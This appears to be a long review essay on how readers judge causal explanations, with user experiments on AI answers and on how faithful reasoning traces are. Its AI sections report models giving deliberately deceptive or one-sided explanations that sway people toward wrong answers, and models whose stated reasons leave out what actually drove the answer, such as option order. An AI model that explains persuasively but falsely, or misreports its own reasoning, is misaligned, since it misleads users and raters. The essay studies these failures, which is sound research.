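A circular explanation can be true. The bad version's claim that people are better at judging what they know themselves may well be correct. These experiments therefore measure how readily people accept an explanation that gives no reason, which is a different failure from believing a wrong reason. The two failures are related, because a reader who doesn't notice the missing reason probably hasn't examined the link between cause and effect.

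### Length, jargon and talk of mechanisms

Adding neuroscience to an explanation usually makes it longer, and people like longer explanations. *Deconstructing the Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations*, a 2015 paper by Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins, found the preference for length among 322 people. But length doesn't seem to account for all of neuroscience's appeal. According to *Neuroscientific evidence in the courtroom*, a review of how such evidence affects legal and other judgments, the follow-up work found that the effect depended on neither length nor jargon.

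Brain pictures were once a popular explanation too. A 2008 experiment found that a brain image made the accompanying text more credible. Michael, Newman and colleagues (2013), in *On the (non)persuasive power of a brain image*, tried to build on this result and failed, so they ran ten replications with nearly 2,000 people, which did not reproduce the original result. *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations*, by Fernandez-Duque and colleagues, describes an experiment in which a picture likewise added nothing once the text mentioned neuroscience.

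A better candidate is the impression of a mechanism. Väth and colleagues cite a 2016 study in which people preferred explanations from several sciences when they included *reductive* information, about smaller parts or more basic processes, even if it was logically irrelevant. Real mechanisms often involve smaller parts, so reductive information is a reasonable cue, but it can mislead. "The bubbles grow because of how gas molecules respond to hydrostatic conditions" sounds more scientific than the chatbot's sentence about the diver, but it leaves out whether pressure rises or falls, and why either would make a bubble grow.

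*People’s explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* lists other features that people like in an explanation, whether or not those features make it more accurate. People prefer explanations that give more causes or attach an empty label to the phenomenon. They also tend to favour explanations in terms of purpose, even for natural phenomena that have no purpose. A chatbot can easily supply any of these features without getting the cause right.

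### Correlation read as causation

People also accept causal claims that go beyond the evidence. In *Causal theory error in college students’ understanding of science studies*, Seifert, Harrington and colleagues (2022) use the term *causal theory error* for inferring or accepting a causal claim from a correlation. They describe a field study in which Bleske-Rechek and colleagues (2015) approached people in restaurants and other everyday settings and had them read about research linking two things, such as video games and aggressive behaviour in the playground. Some participants read that the researchers had randomly assigned people to groups, which can support a causal conclusion, while others read that the researchers had only carried out a survey.

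Across three scenarios, 63% of people who read about a survey drew a causal conclusion from it, just as often as people who read about an experiment. If accepting the conclusion from an experiment counts as a hit and accepting it from a survey as a false positive, people's sensitivity to the difference was about zero. They also favoured the causal direction that matched common sense, and were more willing to conclude that games cause aggression than that aggressive children play more games, although a survey fits both.

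In an online study, Xiong and colleagues asked people about evidence that students who often eat breakfast have higher grades (Seifert and colleagues also review this study). Between 67% and 76% endorsed the claim that eating breakfast more often would raise a student's grades. About 85% endorsed the correct statement that eating breakfast often and having higher grades go together, so people distinguished only slightly between the two claims.

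Seifert and colleagues studied 97 third- and fourth-year psychology students who had already taken statistics. The students read news-style reports of 100 to 150 words. In one report, a survey found that students who listened to music while studying had higher exam scores, and its researchers advised students to listen to music. The participants rated the studies on five-point scales, giving them an average of 3.15 for quality and 3.37 for how well they supported the causal claim. About 48% rated the support above the midpoint.

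The ratings did not always reflect what students knew. One student gave a study 4 out of 5 on both scales but also wrote that it couldn't determine cause because it was correlational. A developer who collected only the scores would have counted this student as accepting the claim. Seifert and colleagues suggest that students took "support" to mean that the evidence was consistent with the claim. It was, but the error is to overlook that it was also consistent with other causes. For example, students who listen to music might be less anxious about the exam.

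Brief training helped a little. The students spent about ten minutes on a worksheet about a real report that 84% of top earners had taken a second algebra course in school. The report had led some US states to require the course. A week later, the share of students who rated the support above the midpoint had fallen from 48% to 37%, and the average number of causal theories they could draw for a correlation had risen from 1.7 to 2.4. The effect on the number of theories was much larger (a partial eta squared of 0.25, against 0.04 for the ratings of support). The study had no untrained comparison group, so practice may account for some of the improvement.

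Ordinary teaching may help more. In a study by Mueller and Coon that Seifert and colleagues cite, introductory psychology students misread correlational findings 28% of the time at first and 7% by the end of a term with a special curriculum. *Numerate people are less likely to be biased by regular science reporting* also links the problem to skill with numbers and mentions caveats and better charts as possible remedies.

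A causal conclusion can be true even if the study behind it was correlational. Scientists concluded that smoking kills largely from correlational evidence, after ruling out other plausible explanations. These experiments show that readers often don't look for other explanations, especially if the proposed cause already makes sense to them.

### Added causes

A familiar cause can also make the event itself seem more likely. This conflicts with the *conjunction rule* of probability, which states that two things can't be more likely to be true together than either is alone:

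P(A and B) ≤ P(B)

The rule applies to explanations. "X because Y" can't be more likely than X alone, however good the reason sounds, because it asserts both X and a reason for X.

Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, tested whether people follow the rule that two things together can't be more probable than either one alone. They asked 115 students whether a man chosen at random from a health survey was more likely to have had a heart attack, or to have had a heart attack and be over 55. Fifty-eight percent chose the second option. In another version, given to 90 students, the man over 55 was an unrelated man in the survey, and the share fell to 29%. About half of the original error therefore seems to come from the connection between age and heart attacks.

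Motives had a similar effect. Students read about a businessman under police investigation and ranked several possible findings by probability, including that he was a drug addict. When another finding was that he had killed an employee, 23% ranked it above drug addiction. Other students read instead that he had killed an employee "to prevent him from talking to the police", and 50% ranked that above drug addiction. The second version excludes killings for revenge, self-defence or any other motive, so it should be less likely than the first.

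Tversky and Kahneman also asked people to forecast events in 1983. Each person saw an event either alone or with a possible cause. The estimates below are geometric means.

| Event | People asked | Event alone | With an added cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flood that drowns more than 1,000 people in North America | Students | 2.2% | 3.1% (earthquake in California) |
| Complete suspension of US–Soviet diplomatic relations | Mostly professional forecasters | 0.14% | 0.47% (Russian invasion of Poland) |
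| 30% drop in US oil consumption | Mostly professional forecasters | 0.22% | 0.36% (dramatic rise in oil prices) |

One objection is that people don't take the shorter option literally. A student who sees "heart attack" next to "heart attack and over 55" might assume that the first describes a younger man. But this can't easily explain the forecasts, because each person saw only one version. Tversky and Kahneman propose that people judge how strongly the cause would produce the effect, and that this judgment raises their estimate of how likely the whole story is. An added motive raised estimates most when it was plausible and explained the act, but wasn't one that people would have thought of themselves.

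The effect depends on wording. When students estimated what percentage of men had had heart attacks, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one, 65% gave the combination the higher figure. Asking "how many of the 100 participants" instead reduced this to 25%, and having students first estimate the number of men over 55 reduced it to 11%. People evidently can apply the rule when the question makes them consider the parts separately. Tversky and Kahneman warn that they wrote their problems to produce errors, so the percentages don't show how common such errors are in everyday life.

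Raters can have a good reason to prefer the longer statement anyway. Tversky and Kahneman point out that a useful message balances how much it tells the listener against how likely it is to be true. A chatbot that answered a "why" question with only "the bubbles grow" would avoid error but wouldn't help the person asking. This creates a problem for developers, because raters may give "the bubbles grow because…" a high score for offering a reason, whether or not the reason is right.

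### The illusion of explanatory depth

To check a reason, people have to know the mechanism, and they tend to think they know mechanisms better than they do. Rozenblit and Keil named this the *illusion of explanatory depth* in 2002. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure:

1. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale of understanding, with examples of shallow, partial and deep knowledge.
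2. They rated how well they understood 48 items, such as zippers and can openers.
3. They wrote a step-by-step causal explanation of how four of the items work.
4. They answered a question that required knowledge of the mechanism, and then read an expert's explanation.
5. They rated their understanding of the items again.

People rated their own understanding lower after trying to explain how something worked. They overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of film plots, procedures such as cooking pasta, or facts such as capital cities, so a general loss of confidence from being tested doesn't fully explain the drop. Other researchers have since found the illusion in children and in experts.

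Part of the reason may be that people confuse different kinds of understanding. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that people who know how to operate a device can mistake this for knowing how its parts work. *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding* makes a similar point about nature, where people assume they understand the mechanism because they understand what they can observe. For example, someone who has often watched bubbles swell as they rise may feel qualified to judge why they swell.

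Rozenblit and Keil's participants judged their own knowledge, not someone else's explanation, so the experiment doesn't give an error rate for raters. But like the illusion of knowing in reading, it is a reason not to rely on a rater's feeling of understanding. Writing out the mechanism made participants more realistic about what they understood, and most rating forms don't include that step. Reading a ready-made answer may strengthen this illusion. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, a 2026 essay, argues that people may credit themselves with knowledge they could easily get from a search engine or an AI system, and may mistake a shallow explanation for a deep one if they trust its source.

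### Specialists choosing between real and altered results

Specialists should find it easier to spot false claims in their own field, and a test called BrainBench gives some idea of how much easier. To build it, Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, took abstracts published in the *Journal of Neuroscience* in 2023 and changed the results while keeping the background and methods. For example, they swapped the roles of two brain regions, or replaced "decreases" with "increases", as in the diver sentence. They then adjusted the rest of the abstract to keep it coherent, so a reader couldn't find the altered version by looking for a contradiction.

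The 171 neuroscientists in the analysis had an average of ten years' experience. Each saw nine pairs of abstracts and chose the version they thought was real. The researchers discarded trials in which people recognised the study. They gave the same task to 15 language models, mostly released in 2022 and 2023, and treated the version with the lower *perplexity*, a measure of how improbable a text is under the model, as the model's choice.

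The last column below converts accuracy into sensitivity with the standard formula for a choice between two options, d′ = √2 × z(accuracy).

| | Accuracy | Approximate d′ |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50% | 0 |
| Neuroscientists | 63.4% | 0.48 |
| Neuroscientists' answers in the top fifth for self-rated expertise on the item | 66.2% | 0.59 |
| Language models, average | 81.4% | 1.26 |

The specialists did better than chance, and those who claimed the most expertise did slightly better than the rest. They were also more often right when they felt sure. But they chose the altered abstract more than a third of the time, even though they had been told that one of the two was wrong.

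BrainBench measures how well people predict the result of a new experiment from its methods, so it doesn't show that experts miss a third of the false explanations they read. Participants did not have to judge whether a stated cause produced an effect, and a neuroscientist could understand all the relevant theory and still guess wrong because the brain did something unexpected. The answer key is also only what one study reported, and Luo and colleagues acknowledge that individual studies can be noisy and may not replicate. The rules also barred participants from consulting outside sources, which an expert rater with enough time could do.

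The models' score of 81.4% also calls for caution because it is based on perplexity, which is calculated from a model's internal probabilities. It doesn't show how accurately a model would grade explanations if asked. Versions tuned for conversation did worse than their base models. Luo and colleagues trained a very small model, with 124 million parameters, only on neuroscience publications, and it scored 63%, about the same as the human experts.

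The models relied on the background and methods, not just on odd phrases, since they did much worse when they saw only the altered sentences. Still, they can score well without reading as people do. *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) reports that models trained on scientific text written backwards also excelled at BrainBench, and concludes that language models are general pattern learners. Passing a test that such models can pass is weak evidence that the test-taker could explain why a result came out as it did.

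## User experiments: whether explanations help people spot wrong AI answers

The neuroscientists in the BrainBench test chose between two versions of a result without seeing an argument for either, but chatbots usually give reasons for their answers. These reasons could help people catch mistakes, because a wrong answer often rests on a faulty step that a reader might notice. They could also just make every answer more convincing. To find out which happens, researchers show people a mix of right and wrong AI answers, with or without explanations, and record which answers people accept.

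Earlier studies mostly support the pessimistic view. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, cite a 2021 study by Bansal and colleagues in which explanations made people agree more with an AI system whether or not it was right. They also cite Steyvers and colleagues (2025), who found that people overestimate the accuracy of language models' answers when they see the models' default explanations. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, report that explanations also increased reliance on wrong answers in a small fact-checking study by Si and colleagues (2024), which had 16 people per condition.

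On its own, though, more agreement with wrong answers could be just a shift in response bias, with no loss of sensitivity (d′).

### Exam problems with five kinds of support

Palod and colleagues recruited high school graduates through Prolific, about 25 for each of five conditions. Each person saw eight maths, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's top engineering colleges, with answers from DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model. Four of the answers were right and four were wrong. The researchers wanted people who knew enough to follow an explanation but not enough to solve the problems without one. Four of the problems were the same for everyone, and the researchers drew the rest at random from a larger set.

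The conditions differed in what came with R1's answer:

- *Answer only*: nothing else.
- *Reasoning trace*: the full step-by-step text that R1 wrote before answering.
- *Trace summary*: a summary of that text in under 250 words, by a different model.
- *One-sided explanation*: up to 250 words on why the answer is correct.
- *Two-sided explanation*: up to 250 words on why the answer might be correct, and up to 250 on why it might not be.

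Another model, DeepSeek V3, wrote the one-sided and two-sided explanations. The one-sided prompt told V3 to explain why the answer was correct even when it was wrong, so the text was closer to advocacy than to an honest assessment. For the two-sided version, V3 had to find objections even to right answers. In one example, the case against a correct calculus answer listed errors that someone could have made, such as a wrong sign that would lead to a different option. An attentive reader might notice that none of these errors was in the actual answer.

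Participants judged whether each answer was correct and earned $3 for taking part, plus $0.25 for each correct judgment. In the table below, the first five columns of figures come from the paper. *Precision* is the share of accepted answers that were right, and *recall* is the hit rate. F1 and F0.5 combine the two, and F0.5 gives more weight to precision.

| | Precision | Recall | F1 | F0.5 | Accuracy | False-positive rate | d′ |
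|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 53.3% | 60.9% | 0.569 | 0.547 | 53.8% | 53% | 0.19 |
| One-sided explanation | 56.2% | 75.0% | 0.643 | 0.592 | 58.3% | 58% | 0.46 |
| Two-sided explanation | 59.1% | 67.7% | 0.631 | 0.606 | 60.4% | 47% | 0.54 |
| Trace summary | 55.4% | 64.6% | 0.596 | 0.570 | 56.2% | 52% | 0.32 |
| Reasoning trace | 57.9% | 76.0% | 0.658 | 0.589 | 60.4% | 55% | 0.57 |

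The last two columns can be calculated from precision and recall because half of the answers were right. People who saw only the answer accepted 60.9 of every 100 right answers. These made up 53.3% of all the answers they accepted, so they must also have accepted about 53 of every 100 wrong ones. The paper's direct counts of accepted wrong answers differ from these rates by about a percentage point at most, apparently because the counts include a few more participants.

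People found the task hard in every condition. Even the highest d′, 0.57, is far below the 1.9 that Frick and Schüler's readers achieved when looking for contradictions in stories. When shown only the answer, people did barely better than chance.

All four kinds of explanation were associated with a higher d′ than the answer alone, but they affected people's readiness to accept answers differently. People accepted 57% of answers with no explanation, 66% with a one-sided explanation and about 65% with a reasoning trace. They also accepted 57% with a two-sided explanation, but a larger share of those were right than with no explanation.

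### Whether only two-sided explanations help

The paper's abstract goes further, claiming that the two-sided explanation was the only condition that improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. The paper's figures don't support this. People who saw the reasoning trace were just as accurate (60.4%) as those who saw the two-sided explanation, and their d′ was slightly higher. They accepted more wrong answers, but also more right ones.

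The two-sided explanation has the best F0.5 score in the paper's table, but apparently only because of an error. The table lists an F0.5 of 0.589 for the reasoning trace, whereas its precision of 57.9% and recall of 76.0% give 0.608, slightly above the two-sided explanation's 0.606.

By Palod and colleagues' direct counts, the trace summary raised acceptance of right answers from 60.4% to 66.0% and lowered acceptance of wrong answers from 54.2% to 51.0%, compared with showing only the answer. This contradicts their statement that only the two-sided explanation improved both.

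The paper's main measure, *false trust*, is the share of accepted answers that were wrong. Palod and colleagues write in the introduction that reasoning traces and one-sided explanations significantly increased false trust compared with no explanation. But in their results, false trust was highest with no explanation, at 47.3%. It was 43.9% with one-sided explanations, 43.6% with summaries, 41.9% with traces and 40.9% with two-sided explanations. They suggest that participants knew too little to judge an answer without help, which is plausible but implies that the explanations helped them.

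The statistical tests in the paper's appendix compare every condition with the two-sided explanation, and no other pair. They therefore can't show whether a reasoning trace or a one-sided explanation was better or worse than nothing. Two of the results on accuracy and acceptance are significant:

- People were more accurate with a two-sided explanation than with the answer only (p = 0.032).
- Their odds of accepting a wrong answer were 1.7 times as high with a one-sided explanation as with a two-sided one (p = 0.017).

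Showing the two-sided explanation did not significantly reduce acceptance of wrong answers compared with showing only the answer (p = 0.156) or showing the reasoning trace (p = 0.139). Accuracy was almost identical with the two-sided explanation and the trace (p = 0.933).

The significance of both results depends on the regression model. The paper's simpler estimate of the gain in accuracy over showing only the answer is 7.3 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.6 to 17.0. A plain comparison of percentages gives p-values of about 0.15 for the first result and 0.12 for the second. The first result would also miss the stricter threshold of 0.0125 that is usual for four comparisons.

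The experiment was too small to rank the conditions. With about 25 people in each, the difference between any two values of d′ has a standard error of roughly 0.26, and the largest difference in the table is 0.38. A study would need a little over 100 people per condition to have a good chance of detecting a difference of that size. Until someone runs such a study, two-sided explanations remain promising but weakly supported. The best evidence for them is the comparison with one-sided explanations, which suggests that it is safer for a model to argue both for and against an answer than only for it.

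### Explanations that people found helpful

After each judgment, everyone who had seen an explanation said whether it helped them understand how the model had reached its answer. They said yes for 83% of the one-sided explanations, 72% of the two-sided ones, 64% of the summaries and 57% of the reasoning traces. The one-sided explanations scored highest even though DeepSeek V3 had written them from the question and the answer alone, with no information about how R1 had reached that answer.

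The helpfulness ranking is also a poor guide to accuracy. The reasoning trace ranked last but was associated with the highest d′, while the one-sided explanation ranked first and was associated with the highest false-positive rate. A developer who chose the format users found most helpful would have picked the one that led them to accept the most wrong answers.

Individual judgments show a similar pattern. When people found a reasoning trace helpful, they accepted the answer 87% of the time and were right 56% of the time. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted the answer 36% of the time and were right 67% of the time. Palod and colleagues suggest that traces for wrong answers were often poor, and that people became suspicious when they couldn't make sense of them. But people rated helpfulness after deciding whether to accept the answer, so some may have called a trace helpful because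 they had already accepted its conclusion.

Prior knowledge mattered too. Before seeing each answer, participants said whether they knew the solution, might find it with more time, or couldn't solve the problem.

| Accuracy | "I know the answer" | "I might be able to solve it" | "I cannot solve this" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 80.0% | 47.4% | 46.7% |
| One-sided explanation | 76.9% | 61.0% | 51.2% |
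| Two-sided explanation | 61.5% | 64.0% | 56.7% |
| Trace summary | 79.2% | 51.8% | 57.0% |
| Reasoning trace | 63.6% | 61.7% | 58.9% |

People who claimed to know the answer did best without an explanation. A reasoning trace or a list of objections may have led some of them to abandon a correct judgment, although the figures for this group probably rest on only a few dozen judgments each. The last column is more relevant to raters who work outside their field. In that column, every explanation was associated with higher accuracy, and the reasoning trace did slightly better than the two-sided explanation.

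### Explanations for wrong verdicts on the news

Most participants couldn't work out the exam answers for themselves, but people usually have some idea of whether to believe a news headline before an AI system comments on it. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, collected 11,780 judgments of headlines from 589 people in the US. Their 2024 preprint, *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing Than Honest AI*, reports 23,840 judgments from 1,192 people because it also counts a group who rated trivia statements. The results below are for headlines unless stated otherwise.

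Each participant rated 20 headlines from 1 ("definitely false") to 5 ("definitely true"). After each rating, an AI system gave a verdict of true or false, and participants could revise their rating. About half of the participants saw only the verdict. The others also saw an explanation, which GPT-3 had generated by completing the sentence "This is TRUE because…" or "This is FALSE because…". About half of the explanations supported the wrong verdict, and the researchers call these "deceptive".

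The averages below follow from the coefficients of the paper's main regression.

| What people saw | Belief in false headlines | Belief in true headlines | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right verdict | 1.68 | 3.62 | 1.94 |
| Right verdict with explanation | 1.61 | 3.77 | 2.16 |
| Wrong verdict | 2.39 | 2.61 | 0.22 |
| Wrong verdict with explanation | 2.64 | 2.36 | −0.28 |

The wrong verdict misled people more than the explanation did. Even without an explanation, it almost eliminated the difference between people's belief in true and false headlines. Adding a deceptive explanation moved beliefs about a quarter of a point further in the wrong direction, so people believed false headlines slightly more than true ones. The paper reports larger figures for this added effect (0.32 and −0.72), but these are interaction terms, which measure how the effect of an explanation differs between conditions.

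Danry and colleagues also report that deceptive explanations were more persuasive than honest ones. For false headlines, people changed their ratings by an average of 0.39 points after an honest explanation and 0.68 after a deceptive one. For true headlines, the changes were 0.54 and 0.94. They did not preregister this comparison. They suggest that deceptive explanations may benefit from novelty and emotional content, as fake news does.

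A simpler possibility is that honest explanations had less room to change people's minds, because people may have started out right more often than wrong. Someone who already rates a true headline at 4 can move only one point towards "definitely true" but three points towards "definitely false". The result shows that people didn't resist false explanations very much, but it doesn't show that false explanations are more persuasive than honest ones.

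Participants did resist some of the deceptive explanations. The researchers classed an explanation as logically valid if its reasons would prove the verdict if true, and as invalid if they would not. One headline falsely claimed that Planned Parenthood, a US provider of reproductive health care, had announced an event called "Abort-a-Palooza". The deceptive explanation was that the organisation would launch a nationwide bus tour for a campaign with a different name. This explanation was invalid because such a tour, even if real, wouldn't show that the headline was true.

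For false headlines, valid deceptive explanations raised belief by 0.92 points and invalid ones by 0.57, a significant difference (p = 0.02). Some people evidently checked whether the reason supported the conclusion, which the spray-can readers seem not to have done during ordinary reading. But invalid explanations still had more than half the effect of valid ones, and for true headlines there was no significant difference. These figures are rough because the regression seems to include people who saw no explanations. Each headline also had only one deceptive explanation, so the valid and invalid explanations were about different headlines, and other differences between those headlines could account for the result.

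Personal characteristics gave people little protection against deceptive explanations. People who did well on a test of resisting intuitive but wrong answers were not significantly harder to mislead. When the explanation was deceptive, people who considered themselves more knowledgeable about a topic believed false headlines slightly more than others did. Danry and colleagues attribute this to overconfidence. People rated their knowledge after rating the headline, so the explanation could also have made some of them feel knowledgeable.

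The trivia results show how much people's prior knowledge matters. When the AI system gave no explanation, the regression for the 610 people in that group gives an average belief of 3.48 in false statements that the system called true, and 2.43 in true statements that it called false. Adding a deceptive explanation had no reliable further effect. People who know almost nothing about a statement may simply accept the system's verdict, which leaves little for an explanation to add.

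### Sources and visible contradictions

Kim and colleagues gave people something to check an explanation against, which neither earlier experiment did. Their 308 participants answered eight factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, with help from a fictional AI system called Theta. Theta's answers were right for four questions and wrong for four. Each answer came with an explanation, three links to sources, both or neither. The researchers took the explanations from ChatGPT and the links from the search engine Perplexity, and found that the linked pages were relevant and mostly accurate.

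| | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Approximate d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 |

A negative d′ means people accepted wrong answers more often than right ones. Kim and colleagues deliberately chose questions that most people got wrong in a pilot study, so the wrong answers tended to sound more plausible. We can therefore learn little about everyday questions from the absolute level of d′, and the differences between rows matter more.

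Explanations made people agree more with both right and wrong answers. The increase was larger for right answers, but the difference was not reliable. People also became more confident in both. Sources made people agree more with right answers and less with wrong ones, and this difference was reliable (p = 0.002). When wrong answers came with both an explanation and sources, people accepted them about as often as when they came with neither.

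The sources had this effect even though 189 of the 308 participants never clicked a link. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked gave the correct answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but didn't click. People chose whether to click, so those who did may have been more careful and would have done better anyway. Most people who opened a source still went along with the wrong answer.

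Some participants treated a lack of sources or explanation as a sign that Theta was wrong. In the closing questionnaire, 29 people wrote that they had gone against Theta when it gave no sources, and 28 when it gave no explanation. In this experiment, however, Theta was just as likely to be right without them.

Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers happened to contradict themselves. One stated that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then put Brazil's population at about 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million. Another stated that skin contains a higher percentage of water than lungs, then gave 64% for skin and 83% for lungs. People agreed with wrong answers 70% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83% of the time when it was consistent.

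The contradictions helped, but not much, considering how easy they should have been to find. Each was in a single paragraph of at most 180 words and concerned the question people had to answer. Adults in the reading experiments missed between a third and a half of the contradictions even when they were looking for them, and Theta's users weren't told to look. People who agreed with an answer may still have noticed the contradiction and thought the answer was right. Kim and colleagues also didn't plant the contradictions, so the comparison is between different questions.

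Before this experiment, the same researchers had watched 16 people use ChatGPT freely while thinking aloud. ChatGPT's first answer was wrong in 13 cases, and participants ended up agreeing with it in nine of them. Participants then repeated the tasks with suggestions for follow-up prompts, such as asking ChatGPT to explain why its answer might be wrong. They changed their final answer in only three of 47 cases, but became more confident in 19 and less confident in eight. One participant said they would be able to rely on ChatGPT more "the more explanation it can provide me about the answer". The sample is too small for firm conclusions, but the results suggest extra explanation can increase people's confidence without changing their answers.

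### Error rates, checking and pay

In all three experiments, the AI system was wrong about half the time. This provides plenty of errors to study, but it also affects which explanations appear useful. The table below applies the hit and false-positive rates from the exam experiment to AI systems that are right more or less often, assuming people would behave the same way.

| Accuracy of people's judgments | AI right 20% of the time | AI right 50% of the time | AI right 80% of the time |
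|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 49% | 54% | 58% |
| One-sided explanation | 48% | 58% | 68% |
| Two-sided explanation | 56% | 60% | 65% |
| Trace summary | 51% | 56% | 61% |
| Reasoning trace | 51% | 60% | 70% |
| Accepting every answer | 20% | 50% | 80% |

The two-sided explanation works best when the AI system is usually wrong, and the reasoning trace works best when it is usually right. In the experiment with headlines, explanations increased the difference between belief in true and false headlines by 0.22 points when the AI's verdict was right and reduced it by 0.50 points when the verdict was wrong. On these figures, explanations would help people on balance if fewer than about 31% of verdicts were wrong.

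The table's last row shows that when the AI system is right 80% of the time, accepting every answer would be more accurate than any group's actual judgments. In signal detection theory, someone with a d′ of about 0.5 who expects nine answers in ten to be right should accept practically all of them. Participants may have formed similar expectations from using chatbots, and Kim and colleagues did not tell theirs how often Theta was wrong. What researchers call overreliance could therefore be partly a sensible response to uncertainty. Accepting everything is reasonable for an ordinary user who only wants to be right as often as possible, but a developer learns nothing about a model's errors from a rater who does this.

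The studies also differed in how much participants could check answers. Palod and colleagues tried to prevent checking, since people who can solve a problem themselves don't need the explanation. This isolates the effect of the text well, but it makes their false-positive rates most relevant to raters who neither know a subject nor look it up. Kim and colleagues let people open sources but asked them not to search for themselves. A paid rater with a search engine and enough time could do better than either group, although Kim's participants rarely used even the links provided. Some studies have more encouraging results. For example, Danry and colleagues cite Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), who found that explanations can reduce overreliance on AI systems.

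Only Palod and colleagues paid people for accuracy, and their participants still accepted about half of the wrong answers. The incentive was small. Someone with the two-sided group's average accuracy would have earned only about 15 cents more over the whole session than someone with the answer-only group's average. The other two experiments paid everyone the same regardless of their answers. The tasks were too different for a comparison of the studies to show what better pay would achieve. That would take an experiment that varied only the payment.

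### Judging the explanation instead of the answer

These experiments mainly asked people whether an answer or a headline was true, not whether the explanation was. A participant who accepted a chatbot's answer that a diver's bubbles grow would score a hit, even if they also believed the chatbot's reversed reason about water pressure. Hit rates for answers therefore don't show whether people also accepted false causal claims.

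Kim and colleagues came closest to asking about the explanation itself. After each question, participants rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that Theta's response offered "good justification for its answer". When the response included an explanation but no sources, the average rating was 5.52 for right answers and 5.51 for wrong ones. With both an explanation and sources, the averages were 5.99 and 5.44. The ratings without sources would have given a reward model almost no basis for scoring explanations of right answers higher than explanations of wrong ones.

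## Experiments on explanations of a model's own reasoning

When a model explains why it gave an answer, it is also making a causal claim, but about itself. In the bubble quiz, a model that picked "grow" because that option came first could give the same explanation as one that worked out the effect of pressure, and a rater who saw only the text would have no basis for rating them differently.

Researchers can tell such models apart by changing the question. In an example from Agarwal and colleagues, a model rated the sentence "David Silva took a throw in" as plausible, with the explanation that throw-ins are common in football. When the two answer options were swapped, it rated the sentence as implausible, with the explanation that goalkeepers or defenders usually take throws. A rater who saw only one of these explanations might accept it, but together they suggest that the order of the options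 affected the answer, a factor missing from both explanations.

### Deleting one sentence from a reasoning trace

Reasoning traces look like a record of how a model reached its answer, and people in the exam experiment accepted more answers when they saw one. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether readers can tell which sentences in a trace influence later ones. They first built an answer key by experimenting on the models:

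1. Two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3, solved 15 school maths problems, all correctly. This gave 30 traces, which another language model split into sentences.
2. The researchers picked a target sentence and deleted one earlier sentence, keeping everything else before the target.
3. The model wrote the target sentence again. The researchers had turned off random sampling, so any change had to come from the deletion.
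4. A language model rated how similar the new sentence was to the original on a ten-point scale. A rating of 2 or less counted as a dependence and 8 or more as no dependence. The researchers left out the cases in between.

In symbols, if M(…) is the sentence that the model writes next, q is the problem and s₁ to sₜ₋₁ are the sentences before the target, then the target depends on an earlier sentence s꜀ when

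M(q, s₁ … sₜ₋₁) ≉ M(q, s₁ … sₜ₋₁ without s꜀)

where ≉ means "differs in meaning from". The researchers never deleted the sentence just before the target, because the model would simply have written that sentence again.

Eighty people with university degrees then answered 50 questions each. Each question showed the problem, the trace up to the target, and four marked sentences. The target depended on exactly one of the four. As a hint, participants also saw how the regenerated sentence began. The top half of participants earned a £2 bonus, and the top quarter earned another £3.

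On average, participants answered 29% of the questions correctly, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. Nobody reached 50%. Participants spent about 52 seconds on each question, but those who took longer on a question were no more likely to get it right. A science background, a higher degree and frequent use of AI tools made no significant difference either.

Accuracy was 37.8% on traces from DeepSeek-R1 but only 20.9% on traces from Qwen-3, which is worse than guessing. On the Qwen-3 questions, the cues people used tended to lead them to the wrong sentence. But there were only about 25 questions per model, and the statistical test accounted for differences between participants but not between questions, so some of the gap could come from which questions were included.

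On 25 of the 50 questions, at least half of the participants chose the same sentence. According to the body of the paper, that sentence was right only 40% of the time, or on 10 questions. The abstract gives 42%, which can't be right for 25 questions because it would mean 10.5 correct answers. Across all 50 questions, the most popular choice was also right 40% of the time, so pooling the answers helped somewhat.

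### The sprint problem

One of the questions shows what people were up against. James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the model has to work out the total distance. The target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters", and the options are these:

| Option | Earlier sentence |
|---|---|
| A | An opening remark that James is doing sprints |
| B | A restatement of the problem, including the 60 metres |
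| C | "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." |
| D | "First, let's understand the components here." |

The correct answer is C, although B looks like the obvious choice because it is the only option that mentions 60 metres. Without that sentence, the model's next sentence began "So first, maybe I should find".

It makes sense that deleting B had no effect, since the model could still read the length of each sprint in the problem itself. The effect of deleting C is harder to interpret. The model planned its work instead of stating the length of a sprint, but it may well have stated the length one sentence later and reached the same total of 540 metres. The test covers only the next sentence, so it can't distinguish a change in the model's reasoning from a change in the order in which it wrote things down.

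### Whether the test captures reasoning or phrasing

Other questions in the paper's appendix suggest that phrasing and order account for much of the answer key. In a problem about a slow download, the correct option was a sentence proposing to break the problem into parts. When the researchers deleted it, the model replaced the target with "Let me break it down step by step", which roughly restored the deleted sentence. In a problem about a dance class, deleting a sentence changed "So, 16 divided by 4 is 4" into a sentence that started to multiply 16 by 0.25. This counted as a dependence, although both versions calculate a quarter of 16.

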